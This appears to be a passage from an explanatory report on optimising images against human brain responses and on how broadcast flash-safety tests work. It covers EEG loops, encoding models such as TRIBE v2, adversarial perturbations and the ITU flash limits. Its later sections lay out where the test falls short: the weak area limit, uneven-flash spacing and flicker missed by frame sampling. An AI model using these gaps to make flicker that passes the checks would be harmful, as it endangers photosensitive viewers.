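Luo and colleagues describe their participants as healthy and report informed consent and ethics committee approval, but they don't mention screening for photosensitivity or a history of seizures. Tsoneva and colleagues asked all 62 of their volunteers about photosensitivity, seizures, migraine and headaches, and enrolled only people who reported none of these. Even careful questions would miss people who don't know they are photosensitive. The VEP Booster was already recording EEG, which could have shown an abnormal response, but its score was higher for larger responses and had no penalty for abnormal ones. Luo and colleagues don't describe a separate check for abnormal responses.

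### From a larger response to a seizure

Steady-state responses also occur in healthy people, and a larger one is neither a seizure nor the abnormal burst of a photoparoxysmal response. A link is still plausible, because an image that excited more neurons at once could bring the active area of a susceptible person's cortex closer to the critical size at which abnormal activity begins.

Benedetto, Steinwurzel and colleagues (2026), in *Altered cortical synchronization in photosensitive idiopathic generalized epilepsy*, compared 15 photosensitive patients with 21 healthy people while a lamp flashed in short bursts. They separated the size of the response from the consistency of its timing. For the timing, they used a measure called inter-trial phase clustering:

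$$\text{ITPC} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{i\varphi_j}\right|$$

The angle φ_j is the point the brain rhythm has reached in its cycle at a given moment in trial j, and n is the number of trials. The measure is 1 if the rhythm is at the same point in every trial and 0 if the points are spread evenly around the cycle.

The patients' responses were stronger than the healthy group's, with higher total power at the flash rate (p = 0.005), but less consistent in timing (p = 0.002). When Benedetto and colleagues counted only the part of the response that kept the same timing from trial to trial, the patients' power at the flash rate was only marginally higher (p = 0.051). The patients also had more power at most other frequencies, even at rest, so the difference was not specific to flicker. Twelve of the 15 patients were taking medication, which may have affected the results. Nobody had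 a seizure during the sessions.

Benedetto and colleagues compared the timing of responses from one trial to the next. Their finding is therefore consistent with the earlier point that an abnormal reaction requires a synchronized response, which concerns neurons firing together at one moment. They suggest that strong but poorly timed activity could be an early stage of instability, which more intense or prolonged flashing might turn into abnormal discharges.

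To connect the VEP Booster with seizures, researchers would need to show that its evolved images provoke photoparoxysmal responses in photosensitive people more often than ordinary images that flicker in the same way. A larger response in five healthy people can't show this. Clinicians could run that comparison under medical supervision and stop as soon as the EEG became abnormal.

### MindPilot's simulations and live tests

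The VEP Booster used abstract patterns, but in *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to steer brain responses with realistic pictures that don't flicker. Their system starts with a target, such as the EEG pattern that a particular picture evokes, and searches for images that evoke a similar pattern. It combines a genetic algorithm with a surrogate model that guides an image generator.

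Much of the evidence comes from simulations. The researchers trained neural networks on existing recordings from ten people to predict the EEG that a picture would evoke, then ran the search on those predictions. The predictions were moderately accurate, correlating with the real recordings at up to about 0.34. Noise limits how well any model could do, and a lower estimate of that limit was 0.39.

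In one simulation, the average similarity between the predicted response and the target rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 at the best step of the search. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the best of several steps would beat the average even if the search did nothing. Another simulation compared random guidance with guidance from EEG responses predicted by a model. After ten rounds, the similarity between the generated pictures and the target picture was 0.57 with random guidance, 0.71 with the predicted EEG, and 0.78 when the system could use the target picture itself.

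Ten new participants took part in the live tests. In the first, they studied a target picture for a minute and then looked at a series of other pictures, while their EEG alone guided the search. They also rated how similar each picture was to the one they remembered, and the ratings rose over ten steps. Li and colleagues report a comparison with random guidance only for the simulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in the live test came from the EEG. Similarity scores computed from the EEG also correlated with people's ratings, but that analysis left out four of the ten participants because of poor recordings, and the study records gave no numerical threshold for excluding them.

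The second live test guided the search with participants' ratings instead of EEG. Participants rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy, and the system tried to raise the ratings. The average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. Many of the starting pictures came from standard collections that psychologists use to evoke emotions, so much of the gain may have come from moving away from unpleasant ones. Using ratings is closer to what a platform does, since a rating works much like a "like" button. But a picture that makes someone happier may give them something they value, in which case it is not a perceptual exploit.

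### Differences between people, and the number of responses a search needs

A loop around one person could in principle find images that work especially well on that person. The individual results for the VEP Booster varied widely:

| Participant | Increase in response amplitude | Increase in signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130% | 101% |
| 2 | 28% | 8% |
| 3 | 45% | 27% |
| 4 | 105% | 82% |
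| 5 | 132% | 80% |

These differences don't show that the images suited particular brains. The two people with the smallest first-round responses had the largest percentage gains in amplitude, which would be expected if some first-round responses were low by chance. The fit of the headset can also affect EEG measurements.

Swapping the images between people would test whether those evolved for one person work less well on another. Sen and colleagues evolved separate distractors for each participant, but they leave it to future studies to find out whether the same features distract everyone. Li and colleagues say that their models don't explicitly address differences between people.

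The best evidence that a feedback loop can capture personal taste comes from a 2021 project led by Tuukka Ruotsalo at the University of Helsinki. Researchers used each participant's EEG to work out which faces that person found attractive, and then generated new ones. In a double-blind test against matched control images, the new faces fit the participants' preferences. Because attraction to a face is a preference, the result doesn't show that a search could find a perceptual weakness specific to one person.

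The experiments that used people's live responses needed surprisingly few images. Sen and colleagues evolved 40 distractors per person. The 400 trials would take less than 40 minutes at about a second per answer. The VEP Booster also tested 40 images per person, but each round took 37.5 minutes, so all eight rounds would take five hours.

Loops with animals can collect far more data. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), the responses of monkeys' neurons guided the search, and each picture took only a quarter of a second, including the gap after it. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024) used monkeys' behaviour instead. The researchers stimulated the animals' brains with light and searched for pictures that the animals mistook for the effect of the stimulation. The search typically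 succeeded after five rounds, which took 1,000 to 5,000 presentations. Sen and colleagues used only 40 distractors per person, so a longer search might have found much more.

A platform can easily collect thousands of responses, but most come from different people, and a click carries much less information than a rating or an EEG recording. Suppose one viewer clicks on 5 per cent of ordinary thumbnails and would click on 10 per cent of those containing an exploit that works on them. By the rule of thumb for comparing click rates, a test would need about 300 views of each kind to detect even this doubling. Someone who saw 500 thumbnails a day would need more than a day for each comparison, and their tastes might change during testing. To tailor images to one person's perception, a platform would probably have to use data from similar viewers or a model that predicts the person's responses.

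## Experiments that search on a computer model of the viewer

Tailoring images to one person's perception would take far more clicks than one person supplies. A model that predicts responses removes this limit, because a computer can use it to score thousands of images without tiring a viewer. If the model is a neural network, the search can also follow its gradient, the change to the image that would raise the predicted response fastest.

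However, the search then raises the prediction, which can differ from the real response. For an image x, the prediction is the true response R(x) plus an error e(x):

$$\hat{R}(x) = R(x) + e(x)$$

An image with a very high predicted response will usually have both a strong true response and a large upward error. In an invented example, true responses and errors are independent and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of one unit. The best-scoring of 10 random images would have a prediction about 2.2 units above average, and the best-scoring of 10,000 about 5.4 units. On average, half of each figure would be error, so the longer search would find a better image but overstate the response by 2.7 units instead of 1.1. A search that generates its own images can overstate the response even more, because it can reach images so unlike the model's training data that the errors are much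 larger. Only a test on people can show how much of the predicted effect is real.

### Perturbations computed to fool image classifiers

The cat experiment that Sohl-Dickstein described used a search of this kind. The program starts with a photograph, x, and a network that classifies photographs. It looks for a perturbation, δ, that makes the network assign a high probability to a wrong class, A, while no colour value changes by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 255:

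$$\max_{\delta}\ P(A \mid x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i$$

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such perturbations could also mislead people who had very little time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that also limited viewing time. Each photograph appeared briefly, followed by a high-contrast pattern, and 38 people chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were up to 32 levels. People's error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down. The upside-down version changes the picture by the same amount but has little effect on the networks.

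A perturbation of 32 levels is large, though, and may hide the parts of a picture that people need. Another group of people, given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, still made errors on 13.5 per cent of the perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9 per cent of the upside-down controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may explain some of the effect.

The researchers therefore ran three experiments with smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels, and no time limit. Nearly 400 people took part in each. In the most informative one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner version could not produce opposite answers to the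 two questions.

People chose the version that the networks favoured 55 to 57 per cent of the time, averaged over the four perturbation sizes. With the smallest perturbation, of 2 levels, they chose it 52 per cent of the time. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. We would see 52 per cent if the perturbation determined 4 choices in every 100 and people guessed on the other 96. The same calculation gives about 71 choices in every 100 for the network. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in a Google DeepMind post, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

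The perturbations therefore affect people without their noticing, but only weakly, and in a task that gave them little other information. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what was in a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. The experiments also concerned resemblance to physical objects, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether a perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy, which is closer to what an advertiser would want.

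The choice of model affected how people responded. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbouring regions, with perturbations from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. When people saw one of each, both aimed at the same class, they chose the self-attention version about 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The self-attention network's perturbations contained more edge-like structure, and it relied somewhat more on shape when classifying pictures. Perturbations found by searching on a better model of human vision might therefore affect people more, although two networks are weak evidence for a trend.

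An earlier study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), reported a much higher figure, but it measured something different. The researchers showed 200 people strange patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel", and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had chosen. People were right 74 per cent of the time. They may have relied partly on crude similarities, since bagels are also golden, but most still did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". When the researchers instead asked "What is this?" and offered 48 labels, 90 per cent of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

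These patterns were plainly visible, and people could reason about them. The study shows that people can often tell what a network has responded to, which is useful for anyone inspecting suspicious images. It doesn't show that the patterns change what people see. The agreement between people and the network may depend on which images researchers use, as Veerabadran and colleagues note, citing a critique by Dujmović and colleagues.

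### Still images that appear to move

The strongest example of a search on a model finding images that change what people see involves illusory motion. In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe describe EIGen, a program they first presented in a 2021 preprint. They built it around a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, using footage of an amusement park from a visitor's point of view. EIGen gives the network the same still image 20 times in a row, so the correct prediction is the same image again. If the network instead predicts a slightly rotated image, the program counts the difference as illusory motion.

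The program draws this motion as a set of arrows, and a genetic algorithm evolves images whose arrows score well. Agreement in direction counts for 70 per cent of the score and strength for 30 per cent. The program discards implausibly long arrows and gives a score of zero to any image with fewer than 24 arrows. All the images consist of concentric rings of repeating patterns, as do many existing motion illusions.

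In March 2025, 293 people rated eight of EIGen's images and two well-known illusions. Sinapayen and Watanabe divided each person's ratings by that person's highest, so the scores ran from 0 to 1. *Rotating Snakes*, designed by a person, had a median of 1, and the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, an older human discovery, had a median of 0.25. EIGen's black-and-white rotating images scored between the two, though their margin over Fraser-Wilcox was within the error bars. A control image with no predicted motion scored zero, so people weren't simply reporting motion in every image.

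EIGen's two colour images also had a median of zero, although the program had scored them above 0.8 out of 1. About a third of people saw some motion in them, but most saw none. Earlier scoring rules had produced images with strong predicted motion in which neither the researchers nor other people they asked saw any. Sinapayen and Watanabe revised the rules by trial and error until the results improved, so human perception guided the project even though the search itself used no human ratings.

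Even a service that shows only still pictures could select for apparent motion. The start of real motion draws attention, and illusory motion might also draw attention to a thumbnail. EIGen's raters reported only whether they saw movement, so their answers don't show whether the illusion draws attention.

### How researchers fit a model to brain scans

An *encoding model* predicts the brain response that an image, video or sound will evoke. Most current models use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels.

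Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, fit a model in a fairly typical way. They start with recordings of people watching short videos in a scanner. They then pass the same videos through V-JEPA 2, a network that has already learned to analyse video, and average its internal activity to get a list of numbers, f(x), for each video x. For every voxel v, they look for the weights, w, that best turn these numbers into the measured responses, y:

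$$\min_{w_v}\ \sum_{i} \left(y_{iv} - w_v \cdot f(x_i)\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w_v \rVert^2$$

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the model from fitting noise. The researchers choose the strength of this second penalty, α, by testing 17 values on data left out of the fitting. The voxel's predicted response to a new video is w·f(x).

Suppose a voxel has a weight of 2 for one feature and −1 for another. A video with feature values of 0.5 and 0.2 has a predicted response of 0.8. If a search found a video with values of 5 and 0.2, the prediction would be 9.8. The formula has no upper limit, although the response of a real patch of brain does. The same problem may partly explain why the image that earlier work computed using a brain model had a predicted face response four times that of a photograph.

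### Images designed to excite the brain

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted encoding models to brain scans of two volunteers, each of whom had viewed 10,000 photographs. They then used a genetic algorithm to evolve images with a high predicted response in a chosen visual area. To keep the images recognisable, the program corrected any image whose classifier score for its intended category fell below 0.8. An image of a telephone optimized for a face-sensitive area became a face superimposed on a rotary dial.

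Ten people then did a memory task with images optimized for one of two areas: V1v, part of the primary visual cortex, or hV4, a later stage of visual processing. They watched a series of pictures and pressed a button whenever one matched the picture two places before it. The researchers evolved control images from the same starting points but shuffled the scores in every generation, so the changes accumulated without direction. People recalled the hV4 images more accurately than their controls (p = 0.003), but there was no such difference for the V1v images (p = 0.791).

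The shuffled controls make it unlikely that the breeding process by itself made pictures memorable. But Mukherjee and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two areas, so the difference between them could be due to chance. They also scanned five people and found that the two sets of images excited different parts of the visual cortex. Because this compared the sets with each other, it doesn't show that either excited the brain more than ordinary pictures would. The memory task is also not a direct test of attention capture, because it required people to attend to every picture.

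A later project, *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), compared designed images with the best existing photographs. It adjusts a compact numerical description of an image to raise or lower the brain response that an encoding model predicts, and an image generator turns the description into a picture. A second encoding model, not used in the search, checks the result and can catch errors that the two models don't share.

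The main test targeted the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. The search started from 65 photographs with a predicted amygdala response near zero and made one version of each to raise the response and another to lower it. Six new people viewed these versions in a scanner, along with the original 65 and the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses out of 72,000.

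| Images | Measured amygdala response compared with the near-zero photographs |
|---|---|
| Photographs with the highest predictions | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Generated to raise the response | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Photographs with the lowest predictions | Lower (p = 0.002) |
| Generated to lower the response | Lower on average, but not significantly (p = 0.088) |

The search therefore raised a measured response in people whose brain data had not been used to fit the model. The generated images and the best photographs had similar effects (p = 0.870), though with six participants, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either. Unsurprisingly, the images meant to raise the response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth, while those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles. Chen and colleagues warn that their search may exploit the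 model's prediction errors on unfamiliar images.

The same method can produce images tailored to one person. Chen and colleagues had a separate model for each of eight volunteers, and the images with the highest predicted response in the face area differed from one volunteer to another. Two volunteers' images featured young children, while another's combined adult faces with bright graphic elements. In the group's earlier work, images tailored to a person sometimes excited that person's higher visual areas more than images tailored to somebody else did. However, each volunteer had spent many hours in a scanner viewing thousands of photographs. A platform would need data that is much easier to collect to do this for its users.

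### Evolving video against predicted responses

Tang and colleagues' system, NEvo, extends the search to two-second videos. It evolves text prompts instead of pixels. Each prompt is a set of choices from a menu, such as the subject, lighting, camera movement and rhythm of the action. The search first tests 400 still images, then 200 ways of animating the best one. In each generation of 20 prompts, the top 30 per cent become parents of the next generation.

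The predicted response rose at both stages. The winning videos had higher predicted responses than their own first frames shown as stills, especially in a brain area that responds to motion. Tang and colleagues also tried an established method that follows the model's gradient, but it failed on video. Its clips contained artifacts, and their predicted responses averaged 24 per cent of those for natural videos. Breeding the prompts kept the search among coherent scenes, but it also limits which strange stimuli the search can find.

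All of NEvo's responses are predictions, and Tang and colleagues say that brain scans of people watching the videos are still needed. The best videos for early visual areas contained repeated, colourful, high-contrast textures, and Chen and colleagues' images for the primary visual cortex also had high-contrast patterns. Contrast and repetition are among the properties that make stripes a seizure risk for photosensitive people. Neither team tested its images on patients, and a busy texture can be much less risky than regular stripes. But an optimizer that used the predicted response of early visual cortex as its reward might move towards such patterns.

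### TRIBE v2 and the interest from marketers

In 2026 researchers at Meta released TRIBE v2, a more general model that predicts brain responses to video, sound and language together (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). They trained it on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. It predicts activity once a second at 20,484 points on the brain's surface and, less accurately, in eight deeper regions.

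The model's predictions can match a group's average response better than most individual recordings do. In the dataset with the clearest signals, they correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4, about twice the figure for a typical person in the group. The model also reproduced well-known results, such as which brain areas respond most to faces, places and written words. In an outside test, *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) compared its predictions with an earlier study of people looking at charts. The model matched the direction of 11 of the 14 effects. If each match were an independent coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 3 per cent of the time, but brain effects are rarely independent.

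Marketers soon saw a use for TRIBE v2. The Keyword, a marketing news site, suggested that advertisers could use it to compare advertisements before showing them to anyone. *Ad Brain Scorer*, a public web app, converts the model's predictions into seven scores with names such as "Emotional Engagement". Yesilyurt's *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool* describes software that uses a language model to write 10 to 20 titles for a web page, then ranks them by predicted brain response to forecast clicks. Yesilyurt notes that TRIBE v2's licence allows only non-commercial use.

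These tools assume that a stronger predicted response in certain brain areas means more interest or more clicks. TRIBE v2 learned from brain scans, not from clicks, and d'Ascoli and colleagues say that it treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model behaviour. The assumption therefore needs to be tested separately.

### The test on 48 YouTube videos

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether the predictions track which parts of a video people replay. They describe the model as the original TRIBE, which won a brain-prediction contest in 2025, but the downloadable version they name is TRIBE v2. They ran it on the first minute of 48 popular videos and reduced its predictions for each second, t, to one number, the overall strength of the response across all V points on the brain's surface:

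$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} P_{t,v}^2}$$

Here P is the predicted response at each point. Sahu and Pandey compared this curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph. Both curves tend to follow a common shape over time, partly because viewers often replay openings. This could create a correlation unrelated to content, so they removed a smooth trend from each curve before comparing them.

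The average remaining correlation was 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness did about as well, at 0.040. Separate tests of the visual, auditory and frontal areas, among others, also found no reliable relationship. Sahu and Pandey conclude that the data exclude an average correlation above about 0.14. They had hoped to exclude anything above 0.10, but the sample was too small.

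One of the researchers' checks shows that an engagement predictor can score well without capturing anything specific to a video. They trained a second model to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47. A rule that ignored the brain predictions and copied the average replay curve of the other videos also reached 0.47. When the researchers more thoroughly removed the shape the replay curves share, the second model's output matched a video's own curve no better than it matched the curves of unrelated videos.

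This is good evidence against using the overall strength of a predicted response to find the moments viewers will replay. The evidence is weaker for whole videos. Sahu and Pandey found no sign that videos with stronger predicted responses had more views or likes, but every video in the sample was popular, with at least 80,000 views, so a model that could tell hits from failures might still have shown no link in this sample. Replays also differ from clicks and watch time, since people may replay a moment because they missed a word.

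Real brain recordings might do better than predicted ones. Sahu and Pandey cite studies in which measured activity in reward-related areas helped to forecast which songs or crowdfunding projects would succeed. One of the main areas in those studies lies deep in the brain, and Sahu and Pandey tested only the surface. Researchers could extend the test, because TRIBE v2 can predict activity in some deeper regions. A harder problem is that the released model makes a single prediction for everyone, so it can't represent differences between viewers. When Sahu and Pandey fitted separate models to four people and measured how closely the predictions agreed, that agreement didn't track replays either.

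A weak predictor can also be useful when an optimizer tests many candidates. If a score correlated at 0.14 with the true appeal of thumbnails, the best-scoring of 10,000 random thumbnails would on average be about half a standard deviation more appealing than a typical one. This assumes the relationship holds for extreme scores, where a search is most likely to exploit errors in the predictor. An advertiser could check the shortlist on real viewers, as Meta did with its weak model of advertising text.

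### Whether these models can register flicker

Flicker draws attention and can provoke seizures, so it matters whether a search on an encoding model could find it. The models receive only some of a video's frames. TRIBE v2 takes 64 frames from each four-second stretch, or 16 a second if they are evenly spaced. NEvo's model takes 12 a second. Sampling can disguise a fast flicker as a slow one, just as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly or stand still. With s frames a second, a flicker at rate f appears to have the rate:

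$$f_{\text{apparent}} = \min_{k}\ |f - ks|$$

where k is any whole number.

| Actual flashes per second | Apparent rate at 16 frames a second | Apparent rate at 12 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 |

NEvo's videos run at 24 frames a second. A video that alternated between black and white on every frame would flash 12 times a second, which is within the range that photosensitive people should avoid. A model that took every other frame would receive only black frames or only white ones, so its prediction would be the same as for a still picture.

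Averaging removes more information. TRIBE v2 averages the video features over the whole picture, so the model has little direct information about whether a flash is in the centre or at the edge. NEvo's model also averages over time and makes one prediction for the whole clip, so a short burst of flashes has less effect on the prediction. The scans are also slow. In TRIBE v2's predictions, the response to a picture peaks about five seconds after it appears. According to the documentation of the Brain Encoding Response Generator, software that runs the model, blood flow delays and blurs the response, so a given second of predictions doesn't correspond to the same second of video.

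Even with slow measurements, a scanner could detect flicker if the flicker raised blood flow in the visual cortex for several seconds. A model with enough frames and suitable training videos could then learn to predict that increase. The model would still lack the timing that matters most for seizures, which require neurons to fire in step. It could therefore score drifting stripes, which don't provoke seizures, higher than dangerous flashes. TRIBE v2's training data also came from healthy volunteers, and d'Ascoli and colleagues leave clinical conditions to future work.

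A search on today's encoding models is therefore equally poorly suited to finding dangerous flicker on purpose and to avoiding it. If a video generator added flashes at a rate that the sampling missed, the score would hardly change, so the search would not tend to remove them.

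## How a broadcast flash test works

A broadcast flash test measures how much the picture's brightness changes, how much of the screen changes together and how often, then compares the results with fixed limits. It uses every frame and predicts nothing about the brain, unlike an encoding model that samples 12 or 16 frames a second. Before computers took over this work, a person needed 30 to 60 minutes to check one minute of video, according to Harding and Harding.

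The limits began in Britain, where the Independent Television Commission (ITC), then the country's television regulator, drew up guidelines for broadcasters after the Pot Noodle advertisement of 1993. The international standard, Recommendation ITU-R BT.1702, closely follows the wording of the ITC's *Guidance Note for Licensees on Flashing Images and Regular Patterns in Television* (2001). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) first published the standard in 2005 and revised it in 2018, 2019 and November 2023. The ITU lists the 2023 version, BT.1702-3, as in force. The standard is guidance, and national rules determine who has to follow it.

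### Converting the signal to luminance

A video file stores signal levels, so the test has to assume a screen before it can calculate brightness. For ordinary video, known as standard dynamic range (SDR), ITU assumes that white has a luminance of 200 candelas per square metre (cd/m²). In 10-bit video, a code value, D, of 64 is black and 940 is white. The luminances, L, in ITU's conversion table follow this curve:

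$$V = \frac{D-64}{876}, \qquad L = 200\,V^{2.4}$$

The curve is much steeper at the bright end. A rise of 120 code values adds about 3 cd/m² near black (from 100 to 220), 26 in the middle (460 to 580) and 60 near white (820 to 940). High dynamic range (HDR) video uses different curves and can be far brighter. The ITU assumes a peak of 1,000 cd/m² for one common HDR format and 10,000 for another.

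The software also has to clean up the picture before it measures flicker. In ITU's example sequence, it smooths out noise and fine detail, then estimates and corrects for motion. Without the motion correction, a camera panning along a white fence could set off the test, because each point on the screen brightens and darkens as the posts go by. Running feet and passing trains cause similar trouble. Jordan and Vanderheiden found no usable guidance on how fast a movement must be before it should count as flicker.

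### Finding a flash

A flash is a pair of opposing changes in luminance, either a rise and then a fall or the reverse. Each change must be large enough to count:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{bright} - L_{dark} &\ge 20 && \text{if } L_{dark} < 160 \\
\frac{L_{bright} - L_{dark}}{L_{bright} + L_{dark}} &> \frac{1}{17} && \text{if } L_{dark} \ge 160 \text{ (HDR only)}
\end{aligned}
$$

A change from 30 to 55 cd/m² counts because the difference is 25, but a change from 30 to 48 is too small. If the picture rises from 30 to 55 and then falls only to 40, there is no flash, because the fall is just 15.

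For brighter HDR pictures, the test uses contrast, which is the difference between the two luminances divided by their sum. A change counts if its contrast is above 1/17 (0.059), which means the brighter image must exceed the darker one by more than an eighth. A change from 200 to 230 cd/m² has a contrast of 30/430, or 0.070, so it counts, but a change from 200 to 224 has a contrast of 24/424, or 0.057, and doesn't. At 160 cd/m² an eighth is 20, so the contrast rule and the fixed limit of 20 give the same threshold. At 800 the rise has to be more than 100, whereas the fixed limit would have caught a rise of only 2.5 per cent.

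Under the standard, an SDR picture that alternates between 165 and 200 cd/m² contains no flashes, because its darker image is above 160 cd/m². The same luminances in an HDR programme would count as flashes under the contrast rule, with a contrast of 0.096.

None of the major guidelines specifies how quickly a change must happen. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a picture that brightens slowly over 750 milliseconds and then flashes quickly three times. Software could count seven changes within a second, although the slow one wouldn't look like part of a flash. They propose ignoring any change that takes more than 66 milliseconds, or about two frames of ordinary video. This limit would match their tests of PEAT, a free analyser for web content. PEAT failed sample videos with changes spread over two frames but not those with changes spread over three.

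### Measuring area and counting flashes

A sequence breaks the limits if it contains more than three flashes within any one-second period, each covering more than 25 per cent of the screen. Areas that flash at the same time are counted together, even if they don't touch. Two banners that each fill 15 per cent of the screen therefore exceed the area limit if they flash together, but not if they alternate.

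The ITU doesn't define "together" precisely. This made little difference at 25 or 30 frames a second, but at 120 frames a second a flash can reach one part of the screen 8 milliseconds before another. Jordan and Vanderheiden suggest combining areas that change in the same direction within 20 milliseconds of each other.

Three flashes contain six changes, so the seventh change within a second breaks the limit. Suppose a video at 30 frames a second alternates between 30 and 55 cd/m² over the whole screen. It passes if it switches every five frames, which makes six changes a second, but fails if it switches every four, because some one-second periods then contain eight changes. Fast cuts between bright and dark shots count the same way.

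ITU adds that successive flashes are acceptable if they begin at least 334 milliseconds apart in countries with 60 Hz television, or 360 milliseconds apart in 50 Hz countries. Evenly spaced flashes at these intervals would stay within the limit anyway, so the exception matters only for uneven ones. As Jordan and Vanderheiden read it, a video could show two quick flashes, pause for half a second, show two more, and still pass with four flashes inside one second. Nobody has good evidence on whether that is safe, because the underlying experiments used steady flash rates. Jordan and Vanderheiden recommend dropping the exception.

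### Checking for saturated red

Any change to or from a saturated red counts towards a flash, whatever its luminance. ITU doesn't define saturated red, and it acknowledges that software will probably need a more explicit definition. Two other standards supply one. ISO 9241-391 comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) come from the World Wide Web Consortium. Both treat a colour as saturated red if:

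$$\frac{R}{R+G+B} \ge 0.8$$

R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The other colour in the flash must also be more than 0.2 units away on the colour chart described earlier. A change between pure red and white counts because they are about 0.26 apart, but a change between pure red and a reddish orange about 0.14 away doesn't, even though the orange also meets the definition of saturated red.

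Jordan and Vanderheiden could not establish where the definition's formula came from, and suspect that it began as a working rule in a commercial analyser. The formula includes some pinks and oranges, and even a nearly black colour. They still recommend it for lack of anything better.

The *Pokémon* sequence shows how the red and brightness rules overlap. Its red and blue images alternated at 12 flashes a second and differed in brightness by about 25 cd/m². It would now narrowly fail the test even without the red rule. With a difference of 19 cd/m², it would fail only the red rule.

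### Checking for stripes

The main text of the standard warns against regular light and dark stripes, including curved ones and rows of repeated shapes such as polka dots. The numbers for these patterns are only in an attachment that ITU labels "informative", meaning it offers them as guidance that some national authorities use.

Under these criteria, a pattern may be harmful if it has more than five pairs of light and dark stripes, and the stripes differ in luminance by as much as the two images of a flash. Stationary stripes are potentially harmful only if they also cover more than 40 per cent of the screen. The limit drops to 25 per cent if the stripes flash, swap light for dark, oscillate or change direction. Stripes that flow smoothly in one direction are exempt, which fits the evidence that drifting stripes don't provoke seizures.

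The criteria set no upper or lower limit on the width of the stripes, although width affects the risk. In their 2026 consensus, Fisher and colleagues advise designers to avoid patterns with roughly 1 to 8 pairs of stripes per degree of the viewer's visual field. On a television that fills 31 degrees of that field, six pairs across the screen is only about 0.2 pairs per degree. The criteria therefore treat some very broad stripes the same as the narrower ones that worry experts. In their 2022 review, Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the British and Japanese rules protect at least two-thirds of people with pattern-sensitive seizures.

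### What can still pass

A video fails the luminance test only if it exceeds the limits on brightness, area and rate at the same time. It can therefore go far beyond two of them and pass. Binnie and colleagues estimated in 2002 how much protection the brightness and area limits give on their own, and clinical tests supply a figure for the flash rate. Jordan and Vanderheiden report all three, which the following table sets beside invented clips that would pass:

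| Clip | Limit it respects | Susceptible people who might respond at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole screen, black to white, 3 flashes a second | Rate | 3% |
| Whole screen, 30 to 49 cd/m², 16 flashes a second | Brightness | 7% |
| A quarter of the screen, black to white, 16 flashes a second | Area | 39% |

These percentages are rough because the rate figure comes from a lamp much brighter than a television, and the area figure assumes a 60-inch television at a typical distance. "Respond" means an abnormal EEG, not necessarily a seizure. Even so, the area limit is clearly the weakest of the three.

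Binnie and colleagues also estimated that only 0.1 per cent of susceptible people would remain at risk from video that met the British limits. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.03 × 0.07 × 0.39, or about 0.08 per cent. Their estimate therefore seems to describe a video at all three limits at once, and it assumes that sensitivities to rate, brightness and area are unrelated. If the same people were the most sensitive in all three respects, up to 3 per cent could respond to such a video. The third clip passes the test even though it would be riskier than that video.

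If small, fast flicker raised clicks, an optimizer that had to pass the test could settle just under the area limit.

A quarter of the screen also fills more of a viewer's sight than it used to. Jordan and Vanderheiden used the same model to estimate how many people with photosensitive epilepsy would respond if a quarter of various screens flashed at the most provocative rate and contrast:

| Screen | Estimated share who would respond |
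|---|---|
| 20-inch television, viewed from seven times its height | 12% |
| Smartphone at an average distance | 23% |
| 65-inch television, viewed from 3.2 times its height | 42% |
| Tablet at a child's average distance | 51% |
| 19-inch computer monitor | 57% |
| Virtual-reality headset | 100% |

### Warnings and failures in the Harding analyser

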